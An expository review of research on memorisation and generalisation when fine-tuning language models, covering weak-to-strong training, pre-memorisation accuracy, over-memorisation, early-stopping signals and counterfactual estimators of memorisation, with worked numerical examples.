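Student models almost always did better than the weaker teacher models whose labels they learned from. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. The usual explanation is that the student already has much of the relevant knowledge from pre-training, and imperfect labels are enough to bring it out. But the students recovered only about 10% of the gap when they learned to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer.

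A student that fits its labels too closely will copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even where they disagree with the labels. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed mathematically why early stopping can help too. Their teacher and student are two-layer networks with a random first layer that never changes, so only the second layer learns. The student differs only in having far more neurons. One can write what the teacher has learned as a sum of components, each with a strength λ that depends on the student's features. By time t, the student has learned this share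 of a component:

1 − e^(−λt)

It therefore learns strong components early and weak ones late. In the cases analysed, the truth lies in the strong components and most of the teacher's error in the weak ones.

Suppose there are two components, with strengths 1 and 0.01. The truth is 1 unit of the strong component and none of the weak one. The teacher has learned 0.9 of the strong and 0.3 of the weak, so its squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. At t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the teacher's strong component but only 5% of its weak one, and the student's error is about 0.011. By t = 500 it has learned almost all of both, and its error has risen to 0.099. If training continues, the student ends up as an exact copy of the teacher.

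The same proof shows that the benefit is limited. If error is scaled so that always predicting zero scores 1, a teacher with error L produces a student with error at least ¾L². A teacher that is barely better than always predicting zero therefore cannot produce a good student this way. This limit does not apply to a student that starts from pre-trained weights and may already be better at the task than its teacher. The proof also assumes a student with unlimited neurons and unlimited labelled examples, so it explains how early stopping can help but not when to stop training a language model.

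This student has a supply of fresh examples and never needs to see the same one twice, so when it copies the teacher's errors, it cannot be storing individual labels. It has learned how the teacher errs and will repeat the errors on new inputs. Longer training on a weaker model's labels can therefore harm the student without any memorisation in the causal sense.

The two are harder to separate in language models. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on Llama 3 8B's answers to school mathematics problems and recovered only 7% of the gap. They then had the 8B model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions where its most common answer was frequent enough, which raised the recovery to 99%. Accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%, because the whole gap was under six points.

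Shi and colleagues attribute the poor first result to overfitting on wrong labels. The improvement shows that the discarded examples were hurting the student's performance, but not whether the student had stored individual answers or picked up the teacher's faulty methods. Strict filtering also removed many hard questions, and beyond some point the student got worse. When Shi and colleagues added back some discarded questions with answers from the improved student, the recovery reached 120%, so a student trained on true labels is a useful reference but not an upper limit.

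### Counting shared mistakes

Counting how often the student repeats the teacher's mistakes can overstate copying, because both models may also make the same mistake when a question is misleading or when they learned the same misconception in pre-training. Burns and colleagues turned all their language tasks into choices between two answers, so whenever the student and teacher were both wrong, they necessarily gave the same wrong answer.

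The student trained on true labels shows how much a student would agree with the teacher without training on its labels. Suppose the teacher gets 300 of 1,000 held-out questions wrong, and a student trained on its labels repeats 120 of these errors, an apparent copying rate of 40%. If the student trained on true labels makes 75 of the same errors, only the other 45 suggest that the teacher's labels had an effect.

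This comparison is misleading on the training questions because the reference student has trained on their true answers. It will repeat hardly any of the teacher's errors, so nearly all of the other student's agreement with those errors will look like copying. The reference student should therefore train on a separate set of questions. One can also compare how often the weakly supervised student repeats the teacher's errors on its own training questions and on similar held-out ones. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the 20-point gap suggests that the student stored individual labels, because a faulty method learned from the teacher would affect both rates about equally.

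## How can memorisation be detected on problems that can be reasoned out?

Planted wrong answers reveal memorisation, but most training sets for mathematics contain correct solutions, so memory and reasoning lead to the same answer.

Xie and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, found signs of both memorisation and generalisation. They fine-tuned language models on puzzles where the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The models reached about 100% accuracy on the training puzzles but failed on slightly changed versions, which suggests they relied heavily on memory. Yet as the models memorised more, they also solved more unseen puzzles, so the amount a model has memorised is a poor guide to how well it generalises. Xie and colleagues report that training on worked-out reasoning steps further improved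 performance on unseen puzzles, even when the steps were wrong.

*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at what the model could do just before it memorised each solution.

### One answer, many solutions

A maths problem usually has one correct answer but many correct solutions. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution in the training set halves 48 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72. Kang and colleagues show three model responses. One reaches 72 in different words, one doubles 48 instead of halving it and answers 144, and one reproduces the training solution word for word.

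The response's different wording is evidence against copying, because a model that had only stored the training solution would probably repeat it. This evidence is not conclusive, because the response does the same two sums in the same order, and a model could in principle store the steps of a solution without its wording. A different method would be stronger evidence.

Kang and colleagues measure how close a model is to copying a training solution by calculating the perplexity it assigns to that solution. They count a problem as memorised once this perplexity is at or below a threshold, p. This measures near-verbatim reproduction, not memorisation in the causal sense. Pre-memorisation train accuracy is the best accuracy the model reached on the problem while the perplexity was above p.

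### The calculation

At each checkpoint m, the researchers sample several solutions to a training problem at temperature 0.8. Acc(m) is the share with the correct final answer, and Perp(m) is the perplexity of the training solution. Masked accuracy ignores any success that comes after memorisation:

MaskedAcc(m) = Acc(m) if Perp(m) > p, and 0 if Perp(m) ≤ p

Pre-memorisation train accuracy takes the highest masked accuracy so far, but never more than the current accuracy:

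PreMemAcc(m) = min{ max[MaskedAcc(1), …, MaskedAcc(m)], Acc(m) }

The limit to current accuracy matters only for problems that the model used to solve but no longer does, which Kang and colleagues describe as uncommon. One sentence in an earlier version of the paper, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (November 2024), reverses the inequality by defining a problem as memorised when its perplexity is above p. The formula for masked accuracy that follows uses the correct inequality.

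The table follows two invented problems through four checkpoints, with p = 1.2.

| Checkpoint | Perplexity of the training solution | Problem A: accuracy | Problem A: masked | Problem B: accuracy | Problem B: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model ends with perfect accuracy on both problems, but problem A scores 0.75 and problem B only 0.1. The model could usually find the answer to problem A before it learned the given solution, while on problem B it went almost directly from failing to copying the given solution.

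A perplexity of 1.2 does not imply that the model is copying a solution word for word. It corresponds to an average probability of about 83% per token, so the model would give a 60-token solution a probability of only about 1 in 56,000. That probability rises to 5% at a perplexity of 1.05 and to 55% at 1.01.

A solution can also have low perplexity without being memorised. Once a model has learned how GSM8K solutions look, a short, formulaic solution may be highly predictable even if the model has never trained on it, much as a model can produce "John Doe" without having stored the sentence. Masking would then give a score of zero to a problem the model can solve.

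### A baseline inside the run

SliCK and pass rates measured before training compare the model with its state before the run. Pre-memorisation accuracy compares it with earlier checkpoints from the same run, so a high score means something different.

Suppose a model fails every attempt at a problem before training, but after one epoch solves it 70% of the time in its own words. A split by prior knowledge would only label the problem unknown, while a pre-memorisation accuracy of 0.7 suggests that the model has learned a method. However, a problem the model could solve 70% of the time before training would get about the same score, so the measure does not separate old abilities from new ones. To tell them apart, a researcher also needs the pass rate before training.

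Pre-memorisation accuracy is also specific to one training run. It can be high for a problem at one learning rate and low at another, and calculating it requires sampling answers from many checkpoints. By contrast, a researcher can sort examples by prior knowledge once and use the groups for every later run from the same starting model.

Frequent checkpoints matter because a model that learns quickly may go from a perplexity of 1.9 to 1.05 between two measurements, which would then miss the period in which it could solve the problem without copying. Noise causes the opposite error. If a model solves a problem 50% of the time and is sampled four times at each of three checkpoints, the highest of the three scores will average about 70%.

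By the first checkpoint, the model may also have trained on the problem once. That exposure could contribute to a correct answer in different words, so even a high score does not estimate how well the model would do without training on the problem.

### Predicting test accuracy

If pre-memorisation accuracy measures a general ability to solve problems, its average over the training set should be close to accuracy on new problems. Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They made 52 training runs, with learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. Most runs used the full dataset for one, three or six epochs. Others used half of it for six epochs or a quarter for twelve, which gave the same number of updates as three epochs on the full set.

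| Model and dataset | Training runs | R² between pre-memorisation train accuracy and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 13 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 11 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 14 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 14 | 0.88 |

These figures are from the 2024 version, while the 2025 abstract gives an R² of at least 0.9 throughout. The two accuracies were correlated and also nearly equal. Ordinary training accuracy was a poor predictor, since several runs with nearly 100% training accuracy had very different test scores.

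The high R² is partly due to the wide range of runs. Some learning rates were probably too low for the model to learn much and others too high, and large differences in test accuracy are easier to predict than small ones. The table therefore does not show that the measure could identify the better of two good runs whose test accuracy differs by a point or two.

Kang and colleagues also compared pre-memorisation accuracy with three existing predictors of the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, pre-memorisation accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap. The correlation was −0.72 for the variance of the gradients between batches, 0.59 for the distance the weights had moved during fine-tuning, and −0.04 for average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of examples on which the model's confidence exceeds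 a threshold.

The comparison put ATC at a disadvantage because Kang and colleagues applied it to the training problems, whereas it normally uses unlabelled examples held out of training. A model that has memorised the training problems will be confident about nearly all of them, regardless of how well it solves new ones.

### How p is chosen

Kang and colleagues choose p by trying a range of values, calculating pre-memorisation accuracy with each, and keeping the value that best predicts test accuracy. They therefore choose p using the same test scores that the measure is then used to predict.

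For a single checkpoint, this would make the result almost uninformative. If p is below 1, no problem counts as memorised and the measure equals training accuracy. As p rises, the measure can only fall, and it reaches zero when every problem counts as memorised. If test accuracy lies between zero and training accuracy, some value of p will bring the measure close to it, whether or not the idea behind the measure is right. The evidence is that one value of p works for all the runs with a given model and dataset, despite their different learning rates and training lengths.

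Two further checks make it less likely that the sweep only fitted chance differences. When Kang and colleagues chose p using only one to three training runs, it still predicted test accuracy well in the runs they had left out. A value chosen on one half of the test questions also worked on the other half, although this is an easier check because the halves contain the same kinds of problem. R² falls gradually on either side of the best p, so the exact value is not critical.

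Both checks used Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. Kang and colleagues state that p depends on the model and the task, so a developer who changes either has to repeat the sweep. The sweep requires a labelled test set and a few runs that differ in test accuracy and in how much the model memorised, so a developer with one run, or several similar ones, cannot choose p reliably.

Pre-memorisation accuracy therefore supplements a test set rather than replacing it. It gives a score for each training problem, which a test set cannot do.

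### Altered openings

To check the scores of individual problems, Kang and colleagues tried to steer models away from the solutions they had memorised. They took models that had trained for six epochs on GSM8K or MATH and gave them the training problems again, this time with the start of a solution, either "First" or "We know that". These openings fit almost any solution but usually differ from the opening of the solution in the training set. A model that understands the problem should be able to continue from them.

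Accuracy was nearly perfect on all the training problems with the original prompts, but dropped considerably with the altered openings. The drop was much larger on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy than on those where it was high.

This is good evidence that the score identifies problems on which the model depends on the stored text. Unlike the averages, this result does not follow from the choice of p, because the sweep never used the altered prompts. But low-scoring problems are presumably also the hardest, so a simpler measure of difficulty, such as the pass rate before training, might predict the same failures. The experiment does not show how much the checkpoints add to such a measure.

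### Collecting more of the right problems

Kang and colleagues used the scores to decide what kinds of problem to add to a training set. In each of five rounds, they trained a model on the data collected so far, calculated pre-memorisation accuracy for every original problem, and selected those that scored below 0.75. A GPT model then reworded the selected problems, and they added the new versions to the training set. Of the two invented problems above, they would reword B but not A.

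They compared this with rewording randomly chosen problems and with two other ways of choosing difficult ones. One judged difficulty by the number of lines in the solution for GSM8K and by the official difficulty level for MATH. The other used instruction-following difficulty, which is the model's perplexity on the solution given the problem, divided by its perplexity on the solution alone. A high ratio means that the problem does little to help the model predict the solution.

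Selecting data by pre-memorisation accuracy worked best. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, it needed about half as much data as random selection to reach the same test accuracy. With DeepSeekMath 7B on the three lowest levels of MATH, it was 1.5 times as data-efficient as random selection. The advantage grew with the size of the dataset.

These gains are measured in examples and don't account for computation. Each round requires another training run and repeated attempts at every original problem, so the method makes most sense when new problems are expensive, for instance because people have to write them.

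A low score can also mean that the training set lists a wrong answer. A model that solves such a problem correctly will score zero until it memorises the wrong answer, as the addition model in *Reason to Rote* eventually did. It would make sense to check the answers to low-scoring problems before collecting more like them.

### When test accuracy holds but perplexity rises

Pre-memorisation accuracy can miss a decline in generalisation late in training. Once the model has memorised a problem, masked accuracy on it stays at zero and the earlier maximum no longer changes. After that, the score can fall only if accuracy on that training problem falls, so it could not have detected, for example, the decline in held-out accuracy on factual questions.

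This matters less for reasoning problems if test accuracy stays level after memorisation, as it often does, but a level score can conceal other changes. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on problems from MetaMathQA, an existing dataset built from GSM8K and MATH. After about the first epoch, the model's perplexity on the reference solutions in the GSM8K test set began to rise, while its accuracy on the same questions changed little. In one 20-epoch run, perplexity reached 16 and accuracy was still above 70%. They call this state over-memorisation.

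They attribute this to the training loss. At each position, minimising the loss raises the probability of the token in the training solution and lowers that of every alternative, including tokens that would start an equally valid solution. The model comes to favour one method for each kind of problem. When that method leads to the right answer, accuracy does not suffer, but a test solution that uses another method becomes extremely improbable. For example, if a model gave four fifths of the tokens in a reference solution a probability near 1, the perplexity would reach 16 only if each of the other tokens had a probability of about one in a million.

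Higher learning rates caused over-memorisation sooner, but low ones also caused it after longer training. Test perplexity rose more in larger models, and training all the weights raised it more than using LoRA did.

The pattern also appeared on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, where perplexity rose from 1.66 to 4.08 over ten epochs while accuracy rose from 37.8% to 50.6%. Ruan and colleagues also report the pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5 and accuracy stayed between 22% and 25% from the second epoch onwards. The GPQA example is unconvincing because the questions normally have four options, so a model would score 25% by guessing, and accuracy at that level has little room to fall.

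### What the level score conceals

Ruan and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one LoRA run to find out whether over-memorisation does harm. The model scored 75.6% on GSM8K after epoch 3 and 76.4% after epoch 10, but its test perplexity was about four and a half times as high at the later checkpoint. They then tested both checkpoints in other ways.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
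| GSM8K, ordinary prompts | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K, average over four altered openings | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average on six less familiar test sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Telling training examples from unseen ones (50% is chance) | 65.0% | 75.5% |

Ruan and colleagues altered the openings by adding a sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together". The later checkpoint did worse with all four openings, although it had been slightly better without them. The differences are small, between 1 and 2 points on a test of about 1,300 questions. Because they used test questions, whereas Kang and colleagues used training questions, their result concerns the model's flexibility on new problems, not its dependence on stored solutions.

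The drop in accuracy on the six less familiar test sets is uneven. Nearly half of it comes from MMLU-STEM, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may often have failed to choose an option at all. On another set, the later checkpoint did better.

The other two measures point more clearly to memorisation. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. After epoch 10, the model was more than 90% confident in most of its answers. The last row of the table comes from a membership inference attack, which uses the model's output probabilities to predict whether an example was in the training set. The best of four attacks ranked a training example above an unseen one 65.0% of the time after epoch 3 and 75.5% after epoch 10.

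The later checkpoint also gave less varied solutions. When the researchers drew three or more answers per question, it was less likely than the earlier one to get at least one right. This can matter if reinforcement learning follows, because that training can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2026), whose first author is a different Kang, found that held-out loss and success over many attempts, measured before reinforcement learning, predicted the final results better than accuracy did. In most of its experiments, however, training on half the examples for two epochs worked better than training on all of them for one, so some repetition can help.

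### Choosing a checkpoint

Early stopping relies on held-out accuracy reaching a peak, which may not happen when a model over-memorises. In Ruan and colleagues' LoRA run, validation accuracy was highest after epoch 9, while perplexity was lowest after epoch 2. The epoch 9 checkpoint scored 1.3 points higher than the epoch 2 checkpoint on GSM8K and MATH, but 2.7 points lower on the less familiar test sets.

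With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity had no such benefit. It was 2.95 points worse on GSM8K and MATH and no better on the other sets. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is still within some range. They do not say how wide the range should be, and judging by their results, it probably depends on the training method.

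Two remedies largely avoided this choice. In the first, Ruan and colleagues averaged the weight changes from epochs 3 and 10. The merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the less familiar sets, better than either checkpoint alone. The second multiplies each token's loss by 1 minus the probability the model already gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes 1% of its usual loss. This kept test perplexity after ten epochs below half its usual value, and accuracy on the less familiar sets was 60.9% instead of 58.1%. More than half of that improvement again came from MMLU-STEM.

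### A warning before verbatim copying

Some developers care less about generalisation than about a model repeating private or copyrighted text. A useful measure for them would rise before the model starts to reproduce whole passages. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) proposes one that counts partial copying.

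They fine-tuned eight open models, with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights, for up to eight epochs on sets of at most 5,000 examples, including questions, news summaries and instructions. After each epoch, they gave each model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and let it continue by greedy decoding. They counted the example as memorised if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly.

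Their early signal is the share of 4-, 5- and 6-grams (sequences of 4, 5 and 6 consecutive tokens) in the true continuation that also appear in the model's output, in any order. A 20-token continuation contains 17 + 16 + 15 = 48 of them. If the model gets only the first 10 tokens right, it matches 7 + 6 + 5 = 18, a score of 37.5%. If it gets only the tenth token wrong, it matches 33, or 69%. Both outputs fail the verbatim test.

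In the epoch before a model memorised an example, that example's n-gram score was generally much higher than the scores of examples the model never memorised. The difference was largest for instructions and summaries and grew with model size. Slack and Al Moubayed used this to create a stopping rule that ends training when the average score over the training set exceeds 20%.

Across the six models for which they give full results, the rule reduced the average share of memorised examples from 18.4% to 8.3%. They describe the loss of performance as small, but the models fell short of the best task scores by an average of 7.8%. Another method penalises n-grams during training when the model becomes much more confident about them than it was before fine-tuning. It did better on both measures, with 5.5% of examples memorised and a shortfall of 5.0%, but it requires running the original model alongside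 the new one.

Ordinary stopping rules often came too late, because much of the memorisation happened before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best value. Choosing the checkpoint with the best perplexity left more examples memorised than choosing the one with the best task performance. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, however, the checkpoint with the best perplexity came earlier than the one with the best task performance, so a developer cannot assume that either criterion is always more cautious.

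Slack and Al Moubayed have not yet tested their n-gram penalty on mathematical reasoning, and the 20% threshold, which they chose by trying several values on their own data, may not suit it. Correct solutions to a word problem share many phrases and calculations, so a model that solves Natalia's problem independently could match many of the n-grams in the training solution. Before using the rule on such problems, a developer would have to measure the overlap on problems held out of training and set the threshold above that level.

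## How can one estimate accuracy without training on the example?

Low perplexity and overlapping phrases both suggest memorisation, but either can also occur on a problem the model never trained on. To measure memorisation in the causal sense, one has to estimate how well the model would have done on an example without training on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define this for classifiers as a difference between two probabilities:

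mem(x) = P(correct on x, after training on S) − P(correct on x, after training on S without x)

Here S is the whole training set, and the probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. If networks label a picture correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 90% without training on it, its memorisation score is 0.05. If accuracy without training on it is only 10%, the score is 0.85. For language models, Tiwari and colleagues give a version that averages over random subsets of the training data and allows any measure of performance on x.

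### Training thousands of models

Estimating the second probability requires networks that never trained on x. A single network's result is noisy, so getting the error below 0.1 takes roughly 100 networks per example. A dataset of 50,000 examples would need about five million training runs.

Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation needed by training each network on a random 70% of the examples. Each example is then missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so the same networks can be used to score every example. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on a given example and 1,200 have not, and the example's score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on it. The typical error is at most about 0.035, according to the paper's error bound.

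On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Examples scoring near 0 were typical of their category, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the 32% from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen examples lowered it by 2.6. Memorisation in this sense can evidently help generalisation, for example when memorising a rare picture helps a network recognise a similar new one.

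To save computation, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, another set of small pictures, and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 by the full method. The rest of the network had already trained on every picture, so leaving one out of the last step did not remove its influence. Fine-tuning has the same limitation, because a fact left out of the fine-tuning set may still have been in the pre-training data. Comparing fine-tuned models therefore measures only what they memorised during fine-tuning.

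The scores also describe memorisation by a training procedure, which Lesci and colleagues call architectural memorisation, rather than by one particular model. The 2,800 networks that trained on a picture differ in their initial weights and in the other pictures they trained on. A score of 0.5 could mean that about half of them memorised the picture, but it doesn't show whether a given network did. Feldman and Zhang found similar scores with different types of network, so the scores do reflect something stable about the examples. However, a developer usually wants to know what happened in one run.

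Some alternatives require less compute. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models trained on random halves of a corpus are enough for an unbiased but noisy estimate. Influence functions estimate how the weights would change if one example were removed, without retraining the model. However, they assume a simple loss function and a model that has finished training, so they are unreliable for language models and unsuitable for intermediate checkpoints.

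Branching a run comes closer to measuring the effect on one model. For each of eight random seeds, *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) used four pre-training runs that were identical up to step 199, and inserted passages into the training data at step 200. If two branches differ only in one passage, any later difference between them must come from that passage. However, every new passage needs another branch.

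A developer may only need to know which examples the model is likely to memorise. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, pause training when the median training loss has fallen by 95% and check how well the model's internal representation of each example fits its label. Examples with a poor fit tend to be the ones the model memorises later. This method doesn't require training extra models, whereas computing the paper's ground truth required 100, but it only predicts memorisation and doesn't measure it.

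### Using one run and its held-out examples

Lesci and colleagues estimate memorisation from the checkpoints of a single run. Write Y_c(x; g) for the log-likelihood of x at checkpoint c if the model trains on x at step g, and Y_c(x; ∞) for its log-likelihood if the model never trains on x. The memorisation of x at checkpoint c is

τ = Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

After a model trains on an example, we can measure its accuracy on that example, but we have to estimate what its accuracy would have been without that training, using examples the model has not trained on. This works only for averages over groups, so Lesci and colleagues calculate memorisation for all the examples from the same training step together.

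Their **difference estimator** subtracts the average log-likelihood of held-out examples from that of the trained ones at the same checkpoint:

τ ≈ trained(c) − held-out(c)

This estimator is unbiased if the training examples were chosen at random. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses Wikipedia documents that were randomly assigned to the training or test set. The estimator also assumes that each document has little effect on the model's performance on the others, which seems reasonable for most documents but not for near-duplicates. It goes wrong if the two groups differ from the start, for instance because the developers removed duplicates only from the training set.

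The **difference-in-differences estimator** corrects for such a gap by comparing changes instead of levels. It starts from the last checkpoint before the model trained on the examples, g − 1:

τ ≈ [trained(c) − trained(g − 1)] − [held-out(c) − held-out(g − 1)]

The first bracket is how much the trained examples improved. The second estimates how much they would have improved anyway, as the model learned from other data. The estimate is unbiased under two assumptions:

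- *Parallel trends*: without training on them, the trained examples would on average have changed by the same amount as the held-out ones. They may start at different levels.
- *No anticipation*: training on an example has no effect before it happens. In fine-tuning over several epochs, the starting checkpoint therefore has to come before the first epoch, because by the second the model has already trained on every example.

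Comparing changes also usually makes the estimate more precise, because examples that are hard to predict at one checkpoint tend to be hard at the next. Let ρ be the correlation between an example's log-likelihood at the two checkpoints. If all the measurements have the same variance, the second estimator is more precise when ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.9, its variance is a fifth of the first estimator's.

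### Memorisation in the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues applied the second estimator to Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, during their first pass through the training data. They sampled 100 sequences from each block of 1,000 training steps, along with 2,000 held-out sequences, and measured each sequence's log-likelihood at 96 checkpoints.

Memorisation right after training on a block was stronger early in the run and roughly followed the learning rate, which fell over time. Memorisation of the block then faded as training continued and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing that the test could detect. The pattern in the 410-million-weight model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-weight model.

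By the end of the pass, many of the earlier blocks no longer had a statistically significant effect, while the last ones had the strongest. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes a model store new text strongly but also overwrite older text. They therefore recommend that text a model should learn from but not memorise be placed early in training. An earlier study of the same models found that order made no difference, possibly because it used a different measure.

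The model may have retained something despite the non-significant result, since a sample of 100 sequences could miss a small effect. The checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, so some of the memorisation had probably already faded by the first measurement.

### Separate controls for known and unknown facts

Lesci and colleagues designed the method for a single pass, but a researcher can adapt it to fine-tuning by treating the whole run as one event and comparing the model before and after. Suppose the researcher groups a set of facts by the model's prior knowledge of them, randomly holds out some of each group and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The table gives invented average log-likelihoods for the correct answers.

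| Facts | Before the run | After the run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, trained | −6.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Unknown, held out | −6.0 | −5.2 | +0.8 |
| Known, trained | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Known, held out | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Memorisation is 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 for the unknown facts and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for the known ones. With natural logarithms, training on an unknown fact made its answer about 25 times as probable (e^3.2) as it would otherwise have been, while training on a known fact made its answer about 10% more probable. Held-out known facts improved nearly as much as the known facts in training, as one would expect if the model was mainly learning the answer format. The small improvement on held-out unknown facts could come from learning what kind of answer each question requires, as seems to have happened with the held-out events in *FictionalQA*.

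The trained and held-out facts start at the same value here, so the two estimators agree. If the held-out unknown facts had instead started at −5.7 and ended at −4.9, the difference estimator would give 2.9, while difference-in-differences would still give 3.2.

Known and unknown facts need separate held-out controls because their log-likelihoods would change by different amounts even if the model trained on neither. A new answer format helps the model give answers it already knows, but helps much less with those it doesn't know. Known answers also have less room to improve, since a log-likelihood cannot rise above 0. If the researcher pooled equal numbers of held-out known and unknown facts, their average change would be +0.65. The estimated memorisation of known facts would then be −0.05, which would wrongly suggest that training on them had done slight harm.

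The error can grow when the model starts to forget. Suppose training continues until the held-out known facts fall to −1.3, while the other three groups stay the same. The memorisation of known facts is now 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. Using the unknown controls instead would give an estimate of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

A model can therefore memorise, in the causal sense, a fact it already knew before fine-tuning, if it would have forgotten that fact without training on it. In one run by Kaplan and colleagues, final accuracy was 99% on known facts included in training and 78% on known facts held out. The difference estimator gives 21 percentage points of memorisation, provided the two sets were comparable at the start.

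The comparison between groups still depends on the scale. In log-likelihood, memorisation is 32 times as large for the unknown facts as for the known ones. If we convert the averages in the table to probabilities, it is only about twice as large, because training raised the probability of an unknown answer by 0.13 and that of a known answer by 0.06. Trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on the other, so both are worth checking.

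### A language with a known best score

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an artificial language for which one can calculate how well a model could do using only the rules. The language has 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence contains one word from each of A to E, in that order, and a U word at the beginning or the end. There are 2 × 10⁶ possible sentences, all equally likely.

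The information in a sentence is measured as −log₂ of the probability the model gives it, so fewer bits mean a better prediction. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over the 60 words at each position, which gives 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence. A model that has learned the rules perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training set, gives every valid sentence a probability of one in two million, or log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits. If the average for the training sentences falls below 20.93 bits, the model must have stored information about those particular sentences. This applies only to the average, because a model that slightly favours some words will put some individual sentences below 20.93 bits without having memorised them.

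Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers on half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E words, each with all 20 ways of adding a U word. This gave a million training sentences. Training lasted a million updates, or about 128 passes through the data. They also tested the models on 5,000 combinations that were not in the training data.

Early in training, the curves for training and held-out sentences fell together towards the baseline of 20.93 bits in all three models, so the models were learning the rules and not just the sentences. In the smallest model, both curves stayed close to the baseline. In the middle one, the training curve later fell below the baseline and the held-out curve rose above it. The gap was widest in the largest model, which by the end assigned almost every sampled training sentence a higher probability than the held-out ones. Two further repetitions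 gave similar results.

The training curve can fall only slightly below the baseline. A model that had stored the whole training set and gave no probability to anything else would still need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence, just one bit below the baseline. There is no limit on how improbable held-out sentences can become. A wide gap between the curves must therefore come mostly from worse predictions of held-out sentences.

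Under the difference estimator, the entire gap counts as memorisation, while under the baseline at most one bit counts as stored information. Both can be right, because the first measures the effect of training on a sentence and the second measures how much information the model stored. Without training on a sentence, the model would presumably have done as badly on it as on the held-out ones, so the whole gap is the effect of that training. The same distinction applies to known facts that the model would forget without repetition.

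### Counting memorised bits

Nobody can calculate the best possible score for ordinary text, so Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use a reference model in its place. They ask how many fewer bits it takes to describe a text when the trained model is available as well as the reference. They call this saving unintended memorisation, meaning information about the particular dataset. Generalisation is what the model knows about the process that produced the data. In terms of probabilities, the saving is roughly

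memorised bits = log₂ [P_trained(x) ÷ P_reference(x)]

or zero if the reference model predicts the text better.

One of their examples is the value of 2^100, which has 31 digits and takes about 100 bits to write down. If the reference model can calculate it, it needs hardly any extra bits to encode the digits, so a trained model that gives the right answer has not memorised much by this measure. If the reference model cannot do arithmetic, nearly all 100 bits would count as memorised, even if the trained model had worked out the answer.

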